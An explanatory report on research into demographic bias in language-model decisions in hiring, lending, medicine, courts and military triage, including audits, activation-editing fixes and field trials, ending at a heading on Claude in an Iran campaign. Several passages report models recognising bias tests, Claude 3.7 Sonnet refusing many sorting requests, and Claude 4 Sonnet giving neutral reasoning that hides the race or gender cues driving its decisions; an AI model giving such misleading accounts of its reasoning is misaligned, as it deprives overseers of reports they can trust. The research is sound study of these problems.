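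Models can also recognise a test. In one version of the ranking task, the models saw four files that were identical except for names from four racial groups. Asked afterwards, in an open question, what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. That fell to 2 per cent when the files also differed in quality, as real applications do. The models ranked all four people equally every time when only the names differed. They also gave equal ranks to files that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks do not show that they were hiding a prejudice. Equal ranks are the right answer for identical files, so this version of the test could not reveal whether the models had a preference.

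An audit can also create a false result. Being first on the list improved a person's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any that Vohra and Ravikiran measured for race. If an auditor always lists the white applicant first, the effect of list order will look like racism. The researchers nearly made a similar mistake in one check, when a change in the wording of the question seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. The Black and white names had ended up on different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

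The instructions given to a model also affect the results of an audit. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found ten significant differences in accuracy by race or sex when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered basic prompts, and none when they reasoned step by step first. A hospital's audit therefore covers the system its patients will encounter only if it uses the same prompt.

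Despite these differences, the audits show some consistent patterns. Several found that models recommend mental health care more often for homeless or transgender patients, and all eight models in the mortgage study charged Black applicants more. The strongest recent evidence of equal treatment comes from short files in which only the name changes. Stated traits, dialect and stigmatising notes have produced larger effects, so a good result on names does not show that a model will treat people equally in a court or hospital whose files contain these other cues.

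### What a paired comparison leaves out

Paired comparisons cannot detect disparate impact, but Bowen and colleagues found a possible example of it in a further test. They gave GPT-4 Turbo another 1,000 mortgages, this time with real credit scores and no information about race. It suggested interest rates averaging 0.30 percentage points higher for the Black borrowers. Nearly all of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared borrowers with similar credit risk, so most of it came from differences in financial circumstances.

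That could be a lawful way to price loans. Real lenders' prices showed a similar but smaller average gap, which also largely disappeared after allowing for risk. But Black and white borrowers in this sample fell behind on their payments at similar rates, so the credit information may have exaggerated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. We can't tell from this sample, because it contained only loans that a bank had approved.

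One common check for disparate impact divides the success rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful group. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The invented employment rule, which 60 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men satisfied, would fail with a ratio of 0.75. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.645 by race for an ordinary classifier, not a language model, trained on the COMPAS data. Most audits of language models cannot produce this ratio, because they use invented cases in which every group has the same qualifications.

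A model can treat all groups equally and still give dangerous advice. A patient's race had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but in 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies, it told patients to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital immediately. Most of these errors involved a severe asthma attack.

A gap between groups in a model's decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how people decide the same cases. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites research on human triage in which Black men were 41 per cent more likely than white women to receive too low a priority. A model with half that gap would still discriminate, but replacing it with human triage could widen the gap. Few audits give the same files to nurses or loan officers, so most can reveal a fault in a model but not whether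 the model is worse than the person it would assist.

Audits can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of traits. A model might treat Black men and white women fairly on average and still underestimate the needs of Black women. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined sex and race together in emergency triage. Each added trait multiplies the number of versions of a case an auditor must run, which is easy with a model but leaves fewer cases for each comparison.

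Almost all of these audits test only the model's answer, but in a hospital or a bank a person may review that answer before a decision is made. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing ten Black and five white applicants, and a loan officer reviews all fifteen cases. If the officer corrects every mistake, the model's bias causes no harm except delay. If the officer approves the white applicants but follows the model's advice to refuse the Black applicants, the final decisions will be more unequal than the model's recommendations.

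## Looking inside the models and trying to correct them

An audit compares a model's final answers, so a model can pass even if stereotypes affect how it reaches them. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may sincerely reject a stereotype and still be influenced by it. One of their tools, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly participants sort names, faces and words using two keys. People tend to respond faster when the categories that share a key match a common stereotype.

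### Measuring effort instead of answers

Lee and Lai adapted this test for models that write out intermediate steps before answering, counting the tokens in those steps instead of measuring time (*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, 2025). In one test, each request listed men's and women's names along with words for career and family. Half the requests told the model to put men with career and women with family, and the other half told it to do the reverse. The model then sorted a single name, such as Steve. The instructions determined the answer in both versions, so a model unaffected by the stereotype should have needed about as many tokens for each.

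The researchers ran ten tests, each with 20 wordings, on five models from 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests and ranged from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences, of 0.12 to 0.72 standard deviations, in eight tests.

In the two tests that didn't involve social groups, all five models used more tokens to pair insects or weapons with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. Some of the extra tokens may therefore come from following an odd instruction. But a model that treats "women and career" as odd has still learned the stereotype. It's less clear that the extra tokens do harm, since a model that works for longer might decide more carefully.

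Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved differently, using more tokens for the stereotypical pairings in the tests on race and gender. It refused 21 per cent of all requests, and 84 per cent of those refusals were of stereotypical pairings. o3-mini refused 6 per cent, and 85 per cent of its refusals were of pairings that went against the stereotype. Claude also named the Implicit Association Test in about 16 per cent of its reasoning texts, so its results may partly reflect how it behaves when it recognises a famous test of prejudice, which a nurse's triage notes would not resemble.

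Other research links such associations to decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that stronger implicit associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias. By contrast, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced bias by up to 91 per cent in some settings, though the effect varied by model and type of bias. A hospital therefore can't assume that switching on extended reasoning will help. The link Jia and colleagues found is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that removing the associations would make decisions fairer.

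### Moral categories inside a model

Researchers can test what causes a model's answers by changing its internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. If texts about cruelty tend to shift these numbers in a way that other texts do not, the shift gives researchers a "direction" for cruelty. They can measure how far a new text's activation points in that direction, or add some of the direction to the activation and see how the answer changes.

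*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions matching five categories from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios per category, plus others about breaches of ordinary social convention. To find the direction for a category, they took the average activation for its scenarios and subtracted the average for the contrasting ones. They then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category.

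The researchers tested seven models, each before and after the later stages of training. All five directions distinguished the relevant posts even in the earlier versions, so the models had learned the categories just from predicting text. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others. But the separation was sometimes slight. The researchers report that each direction, measured at the layer where it worked best, ranked a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

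Adding a direction to the activations also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This counts against the view that models only repeat moral phrases, because one internal pattern affected answers to many questions. It is still far from proof of moral competence, because the questionnaire measured agreement with general statements, and a model could endorse fairness there but ignore it when ranking patients.

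Adding moral directions also shifted the models' political answers, in line with the known link in people between conservatism and valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity. An army that strengthened loyalty in a model might therefore also change its political answers. The same intervention was much stronger in some models than in others, so the army would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed supplier.

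### Instructions

The simplest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. In the mortgage audit, a one-sentence instruction removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn that such an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. They submitted 197 simulated mortgage applications to five open models from 2024, each once as a Black applicant's and once as a white applicant's. Even when given full financial details, every model charged the Black applicants higher interest rates on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. On the average loan of $285,000, the largest gap would cost about $910 in the first year.

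Cook and Kazinnik studied how the models handled race by comparing activations for pairs of sentences, such as "A Black man was rejected for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. In Mistral's model, parts of the early layers responded strongly to race when the task was to set an interest rate. When they replaced the applicant's race with a university, the names of Howard, which is historically Black, and Brigham Young, which has very few Black students, also activated the race pattern, so deleting the race field would not stop this model from using race.

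They inferred their warning about instructions from this internal evidence and did not compare different anti-bias sentences. Another of their experiments is better evidence that wording is unreliable. They gave Mistral's model only the applicant's credit score and race, and told it to act as either a white or a Black loan officer. It charged Black applicants 0.31 points more than white ones when acting as a white officer, and 0.37 points less when acting as a Black officer. When it had the full financial details, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 0.14 and 0.07 points respectively. Changing a few words in the instructions could therefore reverse the bias, but the size of the effect depended on what else was in the applicant's file.

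### How realistic detail brought bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They gave models real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and included one of the instructions in each request. When the request contained little else, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

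The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the request described Meta.

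Whenever these gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, so that language probably wasn't the main cause. This is the reverse of the mortgage findings, where models charged Black applicants more. A developer who made a model more favourable to Black applicants in general to offset the mortgage bias could make the hiring bias worse.

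Asking these three models to reason before they answered removed the gap for the Meta description, but the gap returned when the request was also limited to the top 10 per cent. Their written reasoning did not help detect the gap. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed only the signs of race or gender. Its reasoning for those CVs never mentioned race or gender and contained only neutral comments about skills and experience.

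### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations themselves. At each layer, they found the average activation for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as the direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. Let v be the activation for a new CV, u the direction (scaled to length 1) and b the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edited activation is

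v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose that along the race direction, the average is 2 for white applicants and 6 for Black applicants. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, 4. It doesn't change activity in other directions, so information about skills should mostly remain.

When the researchers applied this edit to four open models in the realistic hiring tests, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. There are good signs that the edit generalises. The directions came from short invented scenarios with explicit signs of race, but the edit worked on real CVs and reduced bias even when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse or Emory. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race information from two small models, which roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to differently worded requests.

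The edit slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A customer can't make this edit to a model that is available only through its developer's service, and Karvonen and Marks did not test it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. They also studied only two races and two genders, and their requests usually had no detailed job description, so even the realistic tests left out much of real hiring.

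The same edit could be dangerous in medicine, because doctors sometimes need to take a patient's sex into account. Even in lending, a model that can't represent race may fail to detect that a proposed rule discriminates by race. Someone has to decide where such information is irrelevant, because that can't be worked out from the mathematics of the edit.

Cook and Kazinnik also tried to correct their lending models internally by adding or subtracting some of the race pattern at each layer. The table shows the average size of the difference in interest rates, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), between the two versions of an application when the file gave full financial details and stated the applicant's race.

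| Model | Before (basis points) | After (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 |

Across all their tests, the average reduction was about a third. But they reported results for the same 197 applications they had used to choose the best correction strength, so new applicants might benefit less. The best strength also varied between models and requests. For Mistral's model, it changed sign when the applications named a university instead of stating a race. In one of that model's tests, the average gap shrank but the number of applicants with a gap rose from 58 to 72.

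A more basic problem is that using this correction in a bank could itself be disparate treatment, even though it aims to equalise the results. Cook and Kazinnik applied it to only one racial group at a time, adjusting either the Black or the white applications until the rates matched as closely as possible. To do the same, a lender would have to know or guess each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it. Karvonen and Marks avoided this by applying the same edit to everyone.

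### Copying a chosen decision-maker

Most people would agree that a name shouldn't decide who gets an interview, but they agree less about which of two similarly wounded people a medic should treat first. DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that tries to handle such choices by making an AI system decide as a particular person would. The plan (DARPA, 2022) was to begin with triage in small units, move on to mass-casualty events, and add cybersecurity in a later phase.

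According to DARPA (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax would build the systems, and CACI would run the evaluation. Giving the evaluation to a separate company is a sensible safeguard, although Kitware and Raytheon BBN staff co-authored the results that CACI's team presented.

Those results appear in a presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The researchers measured four attributes of each medic:

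- **Merit focus:** how far the medic gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far the medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay:** how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

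Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how the company's system uses such measurements. A language model scores each available option on the attributes, and a simple formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the medic's. Suppose an attacker and a victim have similar wounds. The model might score "treat the victim first" 0.9 for merit focus and "treat the attacker first" 0.2. The system would then choose to treat the attacker first for a medic who scored 0.4, which is closer to 0.2, and the victim first for a medic who scored 0.7, which is closer to 0.9.

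This design makes the decision easier to check, because a reviewer can see the scores and repeat the arithmetic. But the language model still scores how much merit focus an option shows, and a biased score would lead to a biased choice. Kitware developed the method further in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). The paper tests it on existing question-and-answer datasets, including dialogues about moral rules of thumb, so success there does not guarantee accurate scores for casualties.

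McVay and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff from a group of mostly combat medics. After answering questions that measured their attributes, the participants saw decisions from an AI system aligned with them, an unaligned baseline and a deliberately misaligned system. The aligned system matched its targets better than the baseline on all four attributes. When participants had to choose between the two, they preferred to delegate to the aligned system 85 per cent of the time.

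That matches a goal, reported in Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), of raising delegation from 60 to 85 per cent. The link between alignment and trust was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, which means alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible, because someone forced to choose may consistently pick the slightly better of two systems without trusting either very much.

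The researchers also report that the measured attributes predicted what participants did outside the questionnaire, in a more open virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated and evacuated casualties. This is useful evidence that the questions measured something stable. However, the presentation doesn't report the effect sizes, and a virtual exercise can't show how a medic behaves under fire.

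British medics have since taken part in a similar trial. The October 2025 exercises also covered patients' likely quality and length of life, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an article from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Participants reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made, and learned only afterwards that an AI system had made them. This kept their attitudes to AI from affecting whether they agreed with the decisions, but it does not show whether they would have delegated to a system they knew was a machine. Dstl has published no results from the trial.

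*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes an evaluation of how alignment affects people's willingness to delegate. This is worth measuring because a medic who distrusts a system won't use it in an emergency. But people may trust a system because it shares their faults. A medic who favours casualties from their own unit would probably be comfortable with a system that does the same, but a wounded soldier from another unit would have good reason to object.

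The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. An army using such a system would therefore need a rule that overrides a medic's loyalties whenever one patient needs treatment more urgently than another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that if a model can adopt different values, someone must decide which ones it may adopt, and that decision can be subjective or arbitrary. In the Moment lets the system follow the individual medic, but its designers chose the attributes, and the casualties had no say in either decision.

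### A test on health insurance

A related experiment shows that it can be hard to describe a person's values to a model in words. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, took a method first developed for triage and applied it to choosing an insurance plan. Kitware's *Can Humans Rely on Large Language Models to Make Important Decisions?* (2024) describes the original method, which covered six attributes and used older open models such as Falcon.

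The insurance experiment had three invented customers. Alex avoided all risk, Brie accepted a moderate amount and Chad was happy to take risks. To choose a plan for Brie, the researchers asked the model five times to answer as Brie and five times to answer as one of the others. They added up the votes each plan got from Brie, subtracted the votes it got from the others and chose the plan with the highest total. They compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an older kind of AI program that looks for similar past cases.

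All three systems chose the right plan about 89 per cent of the time. The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, so their accuracy for Brie must have been roughly 70 per cent. The older program did better on her cases. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk like Brie's is hard to describe without using words that also suit the extremes. The voting method may also make her cases harder, because it subtracts votes from a plan that would suit both her and Alex.

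The older program could also work with finer differences, such as a risk tolerance of 0.6 instead of 0.5, but it learned from 5,000 example cases, while the language models needed only a description. The language models are therefore easier to move to a new field, but less precise about people with moderate views, who may be the majority. A stronger model did little to solve this problem, as GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate overall than GPT-4, at 89.5 per cent against 89.2. The experiment can't show how well either approach would match a real person, because the right answers came from a formula for the invented customers' risk tolerance.

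### Training on reasons

Developers can also change the values a model learns in training. According to the summary of the kidney experiments in *Ethical Decision-making with AI* (Khanna, 2026), training on people's choices improved overall agreement with the public but missed finer points of people's preferences. Another approach, used in Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, is to give Claude models reasons for their values.

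Teaching a model reasons might help it generalise better than teaching it rules or examples. A model that has learned only to ignore names on CVs might still react to a college or a dialect. If it had also learned why names are irrelevant, it could apply the same reason to those cues, and could also recognise when a patient's sex does matter. An internal edit that simply removes a direction cannot distinguish cases where a characteristic matters from cases where it does not.

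No one yet knows whether this works for decisions about patients, borrowers or defendants. The 2026 studies of kidney choices and of names on loan files included recent Claude models, but neither compared a model trained on the constitution with an otherwise identical one trained without it. Differences between older and newer Claude models could come from better reasoning, different data or many other changes. Anthropic is best placed to run the comparison with and without the constitution, because it controls the training.

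Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason for caution. Claude 4 Sonnet, which predates the constitution, gave plausible reasons for 63 pairs of contradictory decisions without mentioning what had changed. To find out whether training on reasons prevents this, researchers would need to change a relevant fact and an irrelevant one separately in the same case, and check whether only the relevant one affects the decision.

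The constitution also leaves much of the choice of values to one company. Anthropic publishes the document, so a hospital or a patient can read it and object, which is more than they can do with an unexplained reward score. But a hospital that disagrees with part of it can only add its own instructions or choose another supplier, and the patient usually can't do either.

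## Field trials: what happens when professionals use the models

However a developer trains a model, a professional such as a doctor or judge usually receives its advice first and may correct, ignore or adopt it. Loan officers who review a biased model's advice can therefore narrow or widen the gap between Black and white applicants.

Selective trust can even create a racial gap in wrongful refusals where the model has none. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each group. If loan officers follow four-fifths of these recommendations for Black applicants but only a fifth for white applicants, they wrongly refuse 4 per cent of creditworthy Black applicants and 1 per cent of creditworthy white ones. An audit of the model would miss this gap because it comes from how the officers use the recommendations.

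### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the product was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

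| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures overstate the harm of wrong suggestions compared with no advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product a hospital would buy.

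Professionals such as clinicians can also err by failing to act because the software raised no alarm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error.

### Invented feedback about a person's values

People might resist a machine's opinion more on a moral question than on a mammogram, which has a correct rating. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) tested this at Duke University with choices between two kidney patients, one with a longer life expectancy and the other with more dependents. The researchers told participants that an AI system had assessed their values, but there was no such system and the assessments were random.

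In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, received the assessment and then made the same choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In the second, which had 322 participants, those who received an assessment saw it before making any choices. People told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for people who received no assessment. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect.

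A third experiment, with 369 people, compared the supposed AI with "expert psychologists". The AI assessment raised the share of participants choosing the longer-lived patient from 40 to 45 per cent, which could easily be chance. The same assessment attributed to the psychologists raised it to 60 per cent, a clearly significant change. The evidence that invented AI feedback shifts moral choices is therefore weak. But the experiments predate ChatGPT, and the feedback was one sentence about the participant, whereas a current model can argue at length about the patients.

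### Right answers that people abandoned

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), Cheng, Chan and colleagues studied longer advice from real models. They recruited 162 people online who said they had medical training or clinical experience, and gave them questions from the American medical licensing examination. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer.

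Averaged across the models, participants switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 2.81 per cent of cases, ranging from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6 per cent with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They switched from an incorrect answer to a correct one about six times as often, and overall accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues link the harmful changes to how the models presented information. In one question, a patient had earwax but could hear well. The model's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, and a participant who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer for fear of missing it. The most common reason participants gave for changing an answer was that they regarded the AI as a reliable or expert source.

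Presentation can't explain all of the 2.81 per cent, because some of the models' answers were wrong. Among participants who began with the correct answer, 10.3 per cent abandoned it when the model was wrong and 5.6 per cent did so when the model was right. The 5.6 per cent is better evidence of harm from presentation, although some of these participants might have changed their answers on a second look anyway. The researchers compared different wordings of the same information, but they used language models in place of the human decision-makers. The participants' low starting score suggests that many knew less than a practising doctor.

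### A trial with Pakistan's judges

The largest test in real courts comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages and cites them in the answer.

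The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT and targeted training, with six lectures and practice using it for research, drafting and summaries, and checking its citations. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group received only the general course.

| Group | Judges | Logins compared with control | Prompts compared with control |
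|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | +56 | +212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | +10 | +25 |
| General course only | 182 | | |

Judges used nearly 60 per cent of the prompts to ask for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, they left the decision, the reasoning or the drafting to the model with little guidance. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Targeted training led judges to use the model more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where made-up answers are more likely.

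Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. The published court records ended in 2024, before the general-course and control groups began, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare the output of the three groups. Instead, they compared districts according to the share of their judges who had started JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimated that a district where every judge had done so would resolve 9,239 more cases a year than one where none had. The median share was about 20 per cent, which gives

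9,239 × 0.20 ≈ 1,848 extra cases a year

or 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,201. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1 per cent, a change that was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomised groups, because the assistant was assigned at random among volunteers but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. Reassuringly, the researchers found no significant link between the share of trained judges and a district's earlier characteristics. However, the number of cases resolved nationally rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 to 5.0 million, and small differences in where that rise occurred could produce a 6.3 per cent effect. The paper's summary table also gives a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot exceed 1, so either the table or the data contains an error.

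The effect is also large relative to how much judges used JudgeGPT. For a typical court of 20 judges, it implies about 38 extra cases a month for each trained judge, on top of the usual 115. In 2024, judges who used JudgeGPT in a given month averaged 10 to 24 conversations with it, so each conversation would have had to produce roughly two to four extra decisions. A judge could reuse one good template many times, but something else probably contributed to the rise.

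### What the test for biased language could miss

Faster courts are a benefit only if the decisions remain fair. To check for bias, Mehmood and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score 4,252 written opinions from 0 to 3 on two measures: reasoning hostile to women or supportive of conservative gender norms, and appeal to Islamic authority beyond what the case required.

Targeted training did not significantly change judges' gender or religion scores. The gender score was 0.009 points higher than the control group's average of 0.261. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 points lower to 0.16 higher, so the trial can't rule out an increase of more than half the control group's average. The religion score was 0.030 points lower than the control group's, with a similarly wide interval.

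The paper's conclusion mentions an absence of bias in "case outcomes", but no table in the paper gives outcomes by the litigant's sex or religion. The trial therefore does not show whether women, Christians or Hindus won or lost more often after judges received JudgeGPT. If a judge started refusing maintenance to more divorced women but had JudgeGPT draft each order in neutral legal language, the bias score could stay the same or even improve.

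Appeal rates are only a partial safeguard, because a woman who has just lost her maintenance claim may not be able to afford an appeal. The sample of opinions is also imperfect. Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court judgments, so the researchers relied on those that judges submitted as part of the course, and judges may prefer to submit good work.

### Trials with patients

In Kenya, clinicians often disregarded good advice from a language model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the model, which checked their notes and raised alerts (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025, and the researchers analysed data from 9,347 patients.

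Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0 per cent of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the result was compatible with anything between a 45 per cent reduction and an 8 per cent increase. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors in the records may not detectably improve patients' health, especially when most patients would have recovered anyway.

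Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. In these clinics, underuse of good advice was a bigger problem than automation bias.

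Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the model's effect varied with patients' sex or age. This is a partial test of fairness, but treatment failed for only 196 patients, so the trial could easily have missed a difference. This comparison also doesn't show whether clinicians followed the advice more readily for some patients than for others.

A trial at two hospitals in western China tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist. For patients who used it alone, the average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes. Consultations became shorter for men and women, and at every level of income and education. Equal time savings don't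 show that care was equal, because the same reduction in time could harm some patients and not others.

Tao and colleagues also tested for automation bias by checking whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had read the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. The classifier did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a few copied errors would be too rare for such a test to detect.

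### Comparison with the laboratory

The radiologists and the Kenyan clinicians erred in opposite directions, and their working conditions may explain some of the difference. Accepting a suggested rating took a radiologist no effort. A clinical officer who accepted an alert might have had to order a test, change a prescription or question the patient again, and the median consultation lasted only 11 minutes. The Kenyan clinicians also received the model's comments after they had written their notes, and people may be harder to sway once they have formed a view. The Duke results would fit that explanation, although the researchers there changed other parts of the experiment at the same time.

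Laboratory experiments have also found that people make little use of a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who had access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those who did not scored 74, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Simply giving professionals a model that is more accurate than they are may therefore change very little.

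This makes it hard to predict harm from the audits. GPT-4o recommended mental health assessments far more often for homeless patients than for others, but clinicians who treated its advice as the Kenyan officers treated their alerts would carry out only some of those assessments, and would also fail to follow much of its good advice. Similarly, GPT-5 decided the car accident case alone when it got a perfect score, whereas Pakistan's judges mostly used JudgeGPT to explain the law and help with writing.

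Trials in courts and clinics are a poor guide to lending and benefits, where mistakes can be harder to discover. A clinician who wrongly ignores an alert may see the patient return sicker, but a loan officer who wrongly follows advice to refuse someone will probably never learn that the person would have repaid.

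## Records of real use: targeting, courts, insurers and lenders

Armies are unlikely to run randomised trials of AI in air strikes, and insurers have little reason to let outsiders count their mistakes. Evidence about these uses therefore comes mainly from journalists, lawsuits, official inquiries and surveys. Such records usually exist because someone noticed that something had gone wrong, and they seldom show what people would have done without the software.

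### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented military case involves the Maven Smart System, the American armed forces' main software for planning strikes. Palantir, a data company, builds it for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how the software combines drone video, satellite images, radar signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources.

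Software trained to recognise objects in images draws a yellow box around each possible target. An officer selects a target, and the system compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or missile that could hit it. The officer can then order the attack from the same screen, and none of these steps requires a generative model.

Palantir added language models later. They answer officers' questions in ordinary English, analyse uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and can help develop possible courses of action. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

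In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be true of some decisions, but figures on speed and staffing don't measure rigour. Testing the claim would require a count of wrong targets, which the Pentagon doesn't publish.

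### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

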